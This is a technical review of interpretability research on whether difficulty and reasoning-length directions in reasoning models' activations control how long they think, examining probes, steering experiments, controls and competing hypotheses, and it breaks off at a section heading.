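# Steering difficulty and thinking-effort directions in reasoning models

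## Reasoning length, difficulty directions and activation steering

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. These models usually write more when a problem is harder, and a simple formula applied to their internal activations can predict how hard a question is before they start writing. Since 2025, several research groups have added or removed the signal correlated with difficulty in those activations, then measured how long the model reasons and how often it answers correctly. They want to find out whether the model's encoding of difficulty controls how long it reasons, or only correlates with a separate mechanism that does.

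### How a chain of thought ends

Much of the evidence comes from small open models that DeepSeek made by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. These distilled models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five of them with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and used more of them to express uncertainty or switch approaches.

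A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A special end-of-thinking token ends the chain of thought, and the model then writes its answer. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought.

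In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) express the choice between stopping and continuing as a margin, $m = (z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{end}})/T$, where $z_{\text{end}}$ is the logit of the end-of-thinking token, $z_{\text{best}}$ is the logit of the most likely other token, and $T$ is the temperature. If $T = 1$ and the logits are $z_{\text{best}} = 12$ and $z_{\text{end}} = 9$, the margin is 3, so the most likely other token is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the end-of-thinking token. Adding 2 to $z_{\text{end}}$ lowers that ratio to about 2.7. Small shifts matter because the model makes this choice repeatedly. A model with a constant 2% chance of stopping after each sentence would write 50 sentences on average, while one with a 1% chance would write 100.

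### Longer chains on harder problems

Several benchmarks show that models write more on harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. *OckBench* (2025) reports a similar result for nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, with token use varying widely on the problems they rarely solve. But writing more does not guarantee success. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average token use rose from about 4,000–11,000 at the trivial level to 20,000–61,000 at the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%.

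Problem size alone does not determine reasoning length. In the experiments in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew in proportion to problem size on tasks that theory classes as demanding, but did not grow on easy ones, such as finding the largest number in a list.

Reasoning usually gets longer as problems get harder, but failed runs can be shorter on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into solvability levels from 0 to 3. On failed runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro used 79,100 tokens at level 0 and 54,800 at level 3, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 101,700 to 73,900. The paper interprets this as models abandoning lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. A theory in which length simply rises with encoded difficulty would have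 to explain this drop.

### What counts as difficult

All of this depends on who or what supplies the difficulty label, and the experiments use three kinds.

Human difficulty ratings are based on people's performance or judgment. For example, the competitive programming site Codeforces gives its problems numerical ratings, and other datasets use contestants' success rates in mathematics competitions.

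Benchmark difficulty levels are coarser. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 competition problems and gave each a level from 1 to 5, following the Art of Problem Solving website. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are level 5. Levels are relative to each subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a level 5 precalculus problem.

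Model success rates ignore people altogether. The simplest version is the share of attempts that a model gets right. A more careful one is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its basic form, the Rasch model, the chance that model $j$ solves question $i$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

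where $\theta_j$ is ability and $b_i$ is difficulty. A model of ability 1 solves a question of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time.

These labels agree only partly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models. Its difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.55 with Codeforces ratings and 0.42 with MATH levels (1 would be perfect agreement). In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models and found mostly weak correlations with human measures such as school grade. The number of solution steps had a correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. In *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024),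 however, people who compared pairs of questions mostly agreed with labels derived from model results. Perhaps direct comparisons capture people's judgement of difficulty better than grade levels and step counts do.

The choice of label can also predetermine the result. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that earlier work often measures difficulty by the average length of the chain of thought. A "difficulty" signal built on that label is a length signal by construction, so it would be unsurprising if changing it changed length. In this report, a *difficulty direction* is therefore always one derived from difficulty labels, and a *length direction* (some papers call it an effort direction) is one derived by comparing long with short reasoning.

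### Layers, heads and the residual stream

All of these models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, called the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It reads it, computes something and adds the result. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, write the two steps of a layer as

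$$r \leftarrow r + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(r)), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(r))$$

where LN is a rescaling step. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each position alone. Attention consists of many heads running in parallel. Each head collects a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, multiplies it by its own output matrix $W_o$, and adds the product to the stream.

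Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate how much a single attention head contributed along any chosen vector, and can also add a vector of their own.

### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. The cheapest way to get one is the difference in means. Run the model on hard questions and on easy ones, record the residual stream at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

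$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{hard}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{hard}}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{easy}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{easy}}} h_i$$

In a toy model whose stream has just two numbers, if hard questions average (5, 6) and easy ones average (2, 2), the difference is $v$ = (3, 4). This vector contains everything that differs on average between the groups, so if the hard questions are also longer or contain more geometry, $v$ includes those differences too.

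The other method is a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state: $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. In the toy model, with $w$ = (0.8, 0.4) and $b$ = −1.4, the probe predicts 1 for the average easy question and 5 for the average hard question, as on the MATH scale. For a new question at (4, 3), it predicts 3.2 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 3. The weights $w$ can serve as a direction.

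Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes of this kind on 60 models, using 500 questions per dataset and testing on held-out questions. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants on AMC problems. For difficulty labels derived from model success rates on GSM8K, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty, but the two labels come from different sets of problems, which may explain part of the gap. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained probes to predict reasoning length from the activations just before the chain of thought begins, and reached correlations above 0.8.

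The two methods can find different directions. In the toy example, (3, 4) and (0.8, 0.4) are about 27 degrees apart. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, state that the difference in means coincides with the best linear separator only when the spread of activations within each group is the same in every direction. Otherwise, a probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinates. So two papers that both report a "difficulty direction" in the same model may have intervened on different vectors.

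### Changing a direction

The most common test is activation steering, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the question at (4, 3) moves to (5.5, 5), and the toy probe's output rises from 3 to 5. A negative $\alpha$ moves the question in the opposite direction. Values of $\alpha$ are not comparable across papers, because the effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$ and on how many layers it is added to. Sheng and colleagues use values from −0.2 to 0.2, Sun and colleagues use −0.08 to 0.08 at every layer, and Lugoloobi and Russell use −3 to 3.

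Projection removal deletes the component along a direction. With $\hat{v}$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In the example with $\hat{v}$ = (0.6, 0.8), the component of (4, 3) along $\hat{v}$ is 4.8, and removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84). Once this is done for every question, they all have a value of zero along $\hat{v}$.

Removing a direction has two problems. First, it sets every question's component along $\hat{v}$ to zero, which is not a neutral value. In the toy model, easy questions average 2.8 along $\hat{v}$ and hard ones 7.8, so removal erases the differences between questions and also makes them all look easier than the average easy question. Second, the property may still be readable from other directions. If the experimenter removes the probe's direction (0.8, 0.4) instead of the difference in means, the hard and easy averages still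 differ by (−1, 2), and a newly trained probe could tell them apart. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing methods, describes work that addresses this by repeatedly training a new probe and projecting out its direction. When a removal experiment finds no effect, training a new probe afterwards can help check whether the property is still readable.

The third option is to edit the weights, so that a component can no longer write along the direction. Sun and colleagues do this to the output matrices of selected attention heads:

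$$W_o \leftarrow W_o\,(I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a head's output matrix is the single row (4, 3). When the head's internal value is 2 it writes (8, 6) to the stream. The edit turns the row into (1.12, −0.84), so the head writes (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along $\hat{v}$. Steering adds the same vector whatever the question. The effect of a weight edit depends on the input, because it removes only what that head would have written.

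### Why a probe is not enough

The model may not use difficulty even though a probe can read it so well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of this gap. A network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds $i + j$, a second holds $i + j + k$ and a third holds $k$. For the input 2, 3, 4, these units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ perfectly, but the output weights copy only the second unit, so setting the first to zero leaves the output at 9.

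In larger networks, too, the information a probe can read may differ from the information that affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but swapping in activations from another image no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap did change the prediction, though probes recovered little about the count. A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that probes can beat chance on a concept that is absent from the representation when such a feature is present. Difficulty correlates with many features, including topic, notation and question length.

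*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest warning for steering difficulty and thinking effort. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for directions that encode whether its reasoning is on the right track. By the end of a chain, probes separated correct from incorrect runs with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the directions did not help. In one of the best settings, it corrected 5 answers out of 256 and spoiled 4. Steering did change the length of the chains, so it affected the model's reasoning, but not in the way one would expect from directions that encode correctness.

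*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and then confirm those hypotheses with interventions. That seems right, but interventions also have a problem.

### Matched controls and dose

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change what it writes. The model may become incoherent and repeat itself until it hits the token limit, producing a very long chain of thought. So if adding a difficulty direction makes the output longer, an experimenter can't conclude anything about difficulty from that alone.

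A matched control applies the same intervention to a different target, such as a random or orthogonal direction of equal norm, or randomly chosen heads instead of the selected ones. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares removing features that a probe shares with the model's own computation with removing the same number of features that only the probe uses, or the same number of random features. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing either of the other sets, and the text stayed coherent throughout.

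Random directions are a fairly weak control, however. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given vector, so it may miss everything the model uses. A random control can rule out that any push of that size would have the same effect, but not that the difficulty direction works through topic or length. Testing that requires a control direction that carries topic or length. Random controls need extra care in projection removal, because activations vary very little along most random directions, so removing one hardly disturbs the model.

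The other safeguard is to measure a dose-response curve, using several steering strengths in both directions. Sheng and colleagues, for instance, use nine values of $\alpha$. If a direction controls length, length should rise steadily as $\alpha$ goes from negative to positive. If both signs lengthen the output, or if nothing changes until the text becomes incoherent, the steering is more likely damaging the model than controlling length. It helps to record accuracy and the share of runs that reach the token limit alongside length.

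### Three hypotheses

Researchers agree that a question's difficulty can be read from a model's activations before the chain of thought begins, and that harder questions usually get longer chains. At least three explanations fit these findings.

On the *control hypothesis*, the model estimates difficulty as it processes the question, and later computation uses that estimate to set the length of the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues defend a version of this hypothesis. They argue that the model plans its reasoning length in advance and encodes it in the size of a single vector, which they obtain by subtracting activations on easy questions from activations on hard ones. If the hypothesis is right, shifting the activations along the difficulty direction while keeping the question fixed should lengthen or shorten the chain in proportion to the shift, and by more than matched controls do. Removing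 the direction should also narrow the gap in length between easy and hard questions. A fall in average length would not be enough to support the hypothesis because, as the toy example showed, removal can make every question look easy.

On the *separate-signals hypothesis*, the question drives both difficulty and length, but through different internal signals, so the difficulty signal would predict length without controlling it. Steering along a difficulty direction with its length component removed should then leave length unchanged, however well a probe reads difficulty from that direction, while steering along a length direction should still work. Gjølbye and colleagues show how easily difficulty and length are confused. They measured how directly a model's hidden states travel from the start of a chain of thought to its end. Before they adjusted for length, harder problems appeared to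 give less direct paths, because longer paths are mechanically less direct. After the adjustment, harder problems gave more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic.

On the *stopping hypothesis*, reasoning length is not fixed at the start but depends on whether the model stops or continues at each step, given what it has written so far. Hard problems take longer because the model takes longer to reach a point where stopping is likely. *ESTAR* (2026) likewise treats thinking length as a token-by-token stopping problem. Song and colleagues cut off one model's chains at every sentence boundary and picked the best stopping point with hindsight, which raised average accuracy by 8% and reduced thinking tokens by 72%. No real stopping rule can use hindsight, but the result shows that models often continue well past a correct answer. The hypothesis predicts that the effect of steering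 only the question's tokens will fade as the chain grows, and that shifting the stopping margin during generation will change length without changing encoded difficulty.

Reasoning length could be predictable from the question even if the stopping hypothesis is true. If the model has a 1% chance of stopping after each sentence on hard questions and a 2% chance on easy ones, a probe that recognises hard questions will predict longer chains for them and be right on average, although the model contains no plan for the length.

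The control and stopping hypotheses can also both be partly true, since encoded difficulty might act by making the end-of-thinking token less likely at every step. Many steering experiments are therefore hard to interpret, because a vector added at every token could lengthen the chain either by changing a plan or by shifting each stopping decision by the same small amount. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires an intervention that changes difficulty while holding the length signal fixed.

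## Adding the difference between hard and easy questions

The main evidence for the control hypothesis comes from Sheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). They found that a probe can predict reasoning length before the chain of thought starts, that harder questions shift the model's activations along one shared direction, and that adding that direction while the model runs makes it reason for longer. The third finding is the most important to their argument because it is the only one that comes from intervening on the model.

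### Predicting length before the first word

Sheng and colleagues gave reasoning models problems from MATH and recorded the residual stream at the token that opens the chain of thought, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They then counted the tokens up to the end-of-thinking token. For each layer, they fitted a Lasso regression, which chooses weights $w$ and an intercept $b$ to minimise

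$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for question $i$ and $y_i$ is its reasoning length. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. A probe with thousands of inputs could otherwise memorise its training questions.

They trained on 90% of the problems and tested on the rest. They used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The correlations between predicted and actual length were above 0.8 and were higher in later layers. Sheng and colleagues later added a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the correlation was about 0.84 in the later layers.

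They take this as evidence that the models plan their reasoning length in advance. But the probe could also be using surface features, such as a question's length and wording. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the prediction these features explain, using Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, on the school word problems of GSM8K. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on prompt length and word frequencies reduced the error to 50.5, and a linear probe on the hidden state reduced it to 42.3. So surface features accounted for about half of the probe's improvement. The other half depends on something the model has computed from the question, which could be difficulty, the type of problem or a length estimate.

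### Four nearly parallel vectors

The next step uses the difference in means. For each MATH level from 2 to 5, Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activation on level 1 questions:

$$v_i = \mu_i - \mu_1, \qquad i = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average at level $i$, again taken at the token that opens the chain of thought. This gives four vectors per layer. In each Qwen-based model, the vectors had cosines of around 0.99 with one another at the layer where they were most similar. Their average cosine stayed above 0.9 in the other layers and approached 1 in the last ones. The vectors for harder levels were also longer, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used on questions at those levels.

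A cosine of 0.99 looks overwhelming next to zero, the value one expects for unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. Zero is the wrong comparison here, because all four vectors start from the same point, $\mu_1$. Suppose difficulty had no systematic effect, and each group average were a common vector plus its own unrelated deviation, $\mu_i = c + e_i$, with all the deviations of length $s$ and at right angles to one another. Then

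$$v_i \cdot v_j = (e_i - e_1)\cdot(e_j - e_1) = s^2, \qquad |v_i|\,|v_j| = 2s^2$$

and the cosine is 0.5. The shared endpoint alone produces that much agreement.

A cosine of 0.99 could also arise if levels 2 to 5 had nothing in common but the level 1 average were an outlier, about ten times as far from the common vector as the others. All four vectors would then point away from it in nearly the same direction. This might happen if level 1 contained many unusually short or simple prompts. But the four vectors would then have almost the same length, and they do not, so the growing lengths are as important as the cosines. For example, if the level 5 vector is 25% longer than the level 4 vector and their cosine is 0.99, the step from level 4 to level 5 has a cosine of about 0.8 with the level 4 vector. For unrelated averages, it would be −0.5.

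The averages for the five levels seem to lie close to a line, in order of difficulty. The fit is looser in the distilled Llama model, where the level 5 vector in layer 31 has cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 with the other three. Even a perfect line would not show which property varies along it, because any property that rises steadily with MATH level would produce one.

As further evidence, Sheng and colleagues pass the vectors through the length probe and find that it usually predicts a positive number of tokens. This result adds little, because a linear probe's output for $\mu_5 - \mu_1$, leaving out the intercept, is exactly the difference between its average predictions for level 5 and level 1. Harder questions get longer chains, so any probe that predicts length well must have a positive output here.

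### Steering every layer and position

Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors at each layer and added the average, scaled by $\alpha$, to the residual stream. They used nine values of $\alpha$ from −0.2 to 0.2. They sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off generation after 16,384 tokens.

According to the appendix, they steered at every layer and every token position. These additions accumulate, because a vector added at one layer is still in the residual stream when the next layer adds its own. The distilled 7B model has 28 layers, so if the vectors were all equal, $\alpha = 0.2$ would have added 5.6 times the vector by the last layer. The real vectors differ in length from layer to layer, so the true figure will be different, but $\alpha = 0.2$ does not mean a fifth of the distance between easy and hard questions. The vector comes from the moment before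 reasoning begins, but the steering continues throughout the chain. An experiment to test planning in advance would steer only the question's tokens, or only the token that opens the chain.

On the mathematics benchmarks, negative values of $\alpha$ shortened the chain of thought and positive values generally lengthened it. The length of the final answer hardly changed, which suggests that the vector does more than change how much the model writes overall.

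The vector also changed reasoning length outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, the results were:

| Model | Tokens at −0.2 | Tokens at 0 | Tokens at 0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
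| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 5,882 | 7,274 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |

The effects are much larger in the negative direction. At −0.2, the distilled 32B model wrote 95% fewer reasoning tokens, while at 0.2 it wrote 24% more. Some of this asymmetry may come from the token limit, which cuts off the longest chains.

Strong negative steering also seems to damage the model. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy, yet all three distilled models scored well below that at −0.2. A model that just thought too little should still do about as well as guessing, so scores of 6% or 17% probably mean that many responses contained no usable answer.

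The 14B model is an exception to the positive effect. On GPQA Diamond, steering in either direction shortened its reasoning. The same happened when it wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. It used 7,299 reasoning tokens without steering, 6,733 at −0.2 and 6,494 at 0.2. But when it predicted a given program's output, its reasoning length rose with each increase in steering strength, from 347 to 2,198 tokens. The same vector in the same model can therefore lengthen reasoning steadily on one task and shorten it in both directions on another, which should not happen if the direction simply encoded intended length.

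In the distilled Llama model, the effects were much smaller. Sheng and colleagues describe it as more sensitive to steering and used strengths a tenth as large. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, reasoning length went from 3,457 tokens to 3,042 (−12%) at the lowest strength and 3,654 (+6%) at the highest. Accuracy fell more than one would expect from such small changes. On the 2024 AIME, the lowest strength shortened the chains by 6% but reduced accuracy from 39.0% to 26.7%, a loss of nearly a third of the correct answers. The vector must therefore have disturbed something besides reasoning length.

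### The missing random control

None of these experiments includes a matched control, such as a random direction of equal norm. Other experiments suggest how much difference such a control could make.

*VERS* (2026) transfers a steering direction from a small reasoning model to three larger ones, where it shortens outputs by 30% to 35%. A random direction transferred the same way made outputs 3.5% to 7.2% longer. If random directions had effects of that size in Sheng and colleagues' setup, they could account for all of the 6% increase in the Llama model on MATH500, but not for the 95% reduction in the distilled 32B model.

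Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) provide more reassuring evidence in *The Halt Vector*. They steered the distilled 7B model, one of those that Sheng and colleagues used. Adding a vector computed by subtracting activations in early parts of the chain from those in late parts changed reasoning length strongly. Adding an equally large vector along a different meaningful direction left length essentially unchanged. So in this model, at least, pushing the activations does not automatically change reasoning length. However, they steered one layer at a time, and the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the layer. At the same relative strength, accuracy fell from 72% to 14% when they steered layer 6 but stayed at 72% when they steered layer 24. Sheng and colleagues steered every layer at once, including the early layers where the damage was worst, which may partly explain why their accuracy collapses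 at −0.2.

### Does more reasoning help?

Moderate positive steering seemed to improve accuracy slightly. Sheng and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, before and after steering (OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad-level problems).

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.77 → 83.00 | 28.33 → 29.58 | 44.41 → 44.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.17 → 92.65 | 50.42 → 55.00 | 58.13 → 58.80 |
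| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.67 → 94.05 | 61.25 → 67.08 | 62.19 → 63.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.05 → 94.67 | 63.75 → 67.50 | 63.46 → 64.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90 → 96.03 | 65.42 → 66.67 | 31.25 → 31.25 |

The largest gain, 5.83 points for the 14B model on AIME 2024, is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, the model went from 147 correct attempts out of 240 to 161. On the larger benchmarks, no gain exceeds one point.

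Still, 14 of the 15 results improved and none got worse, which would be unlikely if steering did nothing. But the table does not list the steering strength used for each result. If Sheng and colleagues reported the best of several positive strengths for each model and benchmark, small gains would appear almost everywhere by chance. They also note that accuracy stops improving, and can fall, as $\alpha$ increases further.

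Longer reasoning can hurt accuracy, as it did when the smallest model had to predict program outputs. With steering at 0.2, its reasoning grew from 4,682 tokens to 10,482, and its accuracy fell from 8.7% to 0.8%. Shortening its reasoning raised accuracy to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues found that in long responses this model tends to forget the original instructions or run into the token limit.

### The end-of-thinking token

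To explain how the vector works, Sheng and colleagues looked at the logit of the end-of-thinking token. Negative steering raised it and positive steering lowered it. This logit changed much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response. The smaller effect on the end-of-response token fits with the stable length of the final answer.

If a model has a small, constant chance of stopping at each step, lowering this logit by just 0.5 makes the average chain about $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as long, without any planning. The logit result therefore fits the stopping and control hypotheses equally well.

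Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the logit is a result of planning, not its cause. They support this by multiplying the logit directly, without steering. On MATH500, doubling it barely changed reasoning length in four of the five models. In the 7B model, it cut reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. The model apparently closed its chain of thought early and went on reasoning in the answer. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in every model, and three of them averaged close to the token limit.

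This shows that multiplying the logit is a poor substitute for steering, but the logit could still play a causal role. When a logit is multiplied, the size and even the sign of the change depend on its starting value. Multiplying a logit of 20 by 0.8 lowers it to 16, which makes the token about 55 times less likely relative to the others. Doubling a logit of −5 lowers it to −10, which also makes the token less likely. A fairer test would add a constant to the logit, equal to the average shift that steering produces, and check whether reasoning length changes as much as it does under steering.

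### The first word as another route

The vector may also act through the first word of the chain. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made three distilled models begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference persisted when the researchers replaced only the first word and kept the next 199 tokens fixed. In the distilled 7B model on MATH500, replacing a long-chain opening with "First" cut the remaining reasoning from 2,796 tokens to 1,859. Later positions seem to attend to the opening word. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to it at the few positions where it mattered most, the length gap between "First" and "Okay" chains shrank by 51% to 96%.

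Some of Sheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one example, the distilled 32B model is asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100. Without steering, the chain begins with "Okay" and takes 2,253 tokens, reaching the correct answer of −50 by several methods. With steering, it begins with "First", groups the numbers into 50 pairs and stops.

Sheng and colleagues also measured how steering affects words typical of long reasoning. With steering at −0.2, the value for "Alright" fell by 0.2, while the value for "Wait" changed by less than one hundred-millionth. They report these as changes in logits, but a logit change as small as the one for "Wait" would have no effect. The numbers make more sense as changes in probability at the start of the chain, where "Alright" is common and "Wait" almost never appears. If so, steering made "Alright" about 20 percentage points less likely as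 an opening.

Steering at the last layers could easily have this effect, since little computation remains before the model chooses a word. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained at the final layer to improve reasoning works mainly by making certain opening words more likely.

The first word cannot fully explain the effect, because in another of Sheng and colleagues' examples, QwQ-32B begins with "Okay" both with and without steering, and the steered chain is still much shorter. Forcing the same opening word in every condition would show how much of the effect remains.

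### Detecting and reducing overthinking

Sheng and colleagues suggest two practical uses. One is to detect overthinking before it happens. They took 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and modified each with an attack designed to make a model reason for too long. Their probe predicted much longer reasoning for the modified questions, so a provider could in principle flag such requests or send them to a cheaper model. But the probe may simply be reacting to the changes in the text. A high prediction also doesn't show whether the long reasoning would be wasteful or the question really needs it.

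The other use is to shorten reasoning on easy questions. Sheng and colleagues applied negative steering to the level 1 problems in MATH500 and to 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The reasoning became much shorter and accuracy held up. On GPQA Diamond, however, strong negative steering greatly reduced accuracy, so someone has to know which questions are easy before deciding how strongly to steer.

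### What the vector may contain

The largest problem for the control hypothesis is that MATH levels differ in more than difficulty. Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is a sum of separate parts:

$$h = c + D\,u_D + L\,u_L + T\,u_T$$

where $D$ is the question's difficulty, $L$ is the reasoning length the model expects, and $T$ stands for everything else that varies between questions, such as topic or prompt length. The vectors $u_D$, $u_L$ and $u_T$ are the directions along which these properties vary. Subtracting the average for easy questions from the average for hard ones gives

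$$v = \Delta D\,u_D + \Delta L\,u_L + \Delta T\,u_T$$

and steering adds all three parts at once. If only $u_L$ affects when the model stops, adding $v$ will still lengthen the chain. The four vectors will still be nearly parallel and will still grow with difficulty, provided that expected length and the other properties rise steadily with the level.

The results on science and coding are evidence against topic as the main explanation, because a vector that mostly distinguished, say, geometry from arithmetic probably wouldn't change how long a model reasons about biology. The results don't help separate difficulty from expected length, because a length direction should also work across subjects. Sun and colleagues, among others, have changed reasoning length with length directions alone. When Gjølbye and colleagues removed the effect of length from a difficulty direction, steering along it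 had no more effect than steering along random directions. Sheng and colleagues' experiment therefore supports the claim that something in the hard-minus-easy vector controls reasoning length, but it can't establish that difficulty is what does so.

### Other model families

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen-based models. Their one Llama model is also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it is not a fully independent test.

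In 2026, Merzouk and colleagues extended the prediction result to other model families, testing chat versions of Llama, Olmo and Mistral on up to seven datasets each. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted response length better than the best constant guess. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of that baseline's. These were not reasoning models in this report's sense, and the probe predicted the length of the whole response, but the result makes it unlikely that predictable length is a quirk of DeepSeek's distillation. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a length direction also changed its average response from 227 tokens to 155 or 283, depending on the sign. Merzouk and colleagues did not run a random control either, and they caution that such steering does not show that the model normally uses this signal.

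Their other results fit poorly with the idea that the model fixes its length at the start. If it did, counting down from the initial prediction should be as accurate as reading the hidden state again at each token. In 13 of the 20 combinations, reading it again was more accurate by over a token on average. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length also jumped by about 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched positions. The jump might only reflect how the probe responds to that word. If not, the model revises its estimate as its reasoning changes.

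*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. In Qwen3-32B, probes can predict the final answer to mathematical and logical problems only towards the end of the chain of thought. A model that has not yet worked out its answer could still encode a rough estimate of how long such problems usually take, but it is unlikely to encode exactly when it will finish.

None of these 2026 studies steered with a hard-minus-easy vector. Outside Qwen-based models, the only evidence on it still comes from the distilled Llama model, where steering changed length slightly and reduced accuracy a lot.

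## Steering a small mathematics model towards "easier" and "harder"

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a model along a difficulty direction, but they took the direction from a linear probe instead of a difference between averages. Adding it made responses longer and subtracting it made them shorter, as in Sheng and colleagues' experiment. Unlike in that experiment, steering towards "easier" improved accuracy. The length effect doesn't clearly support the control hypothesis, because at least some of the long responses consist of a single word repeated until the model reaches its token limit.

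### What the probes picked up

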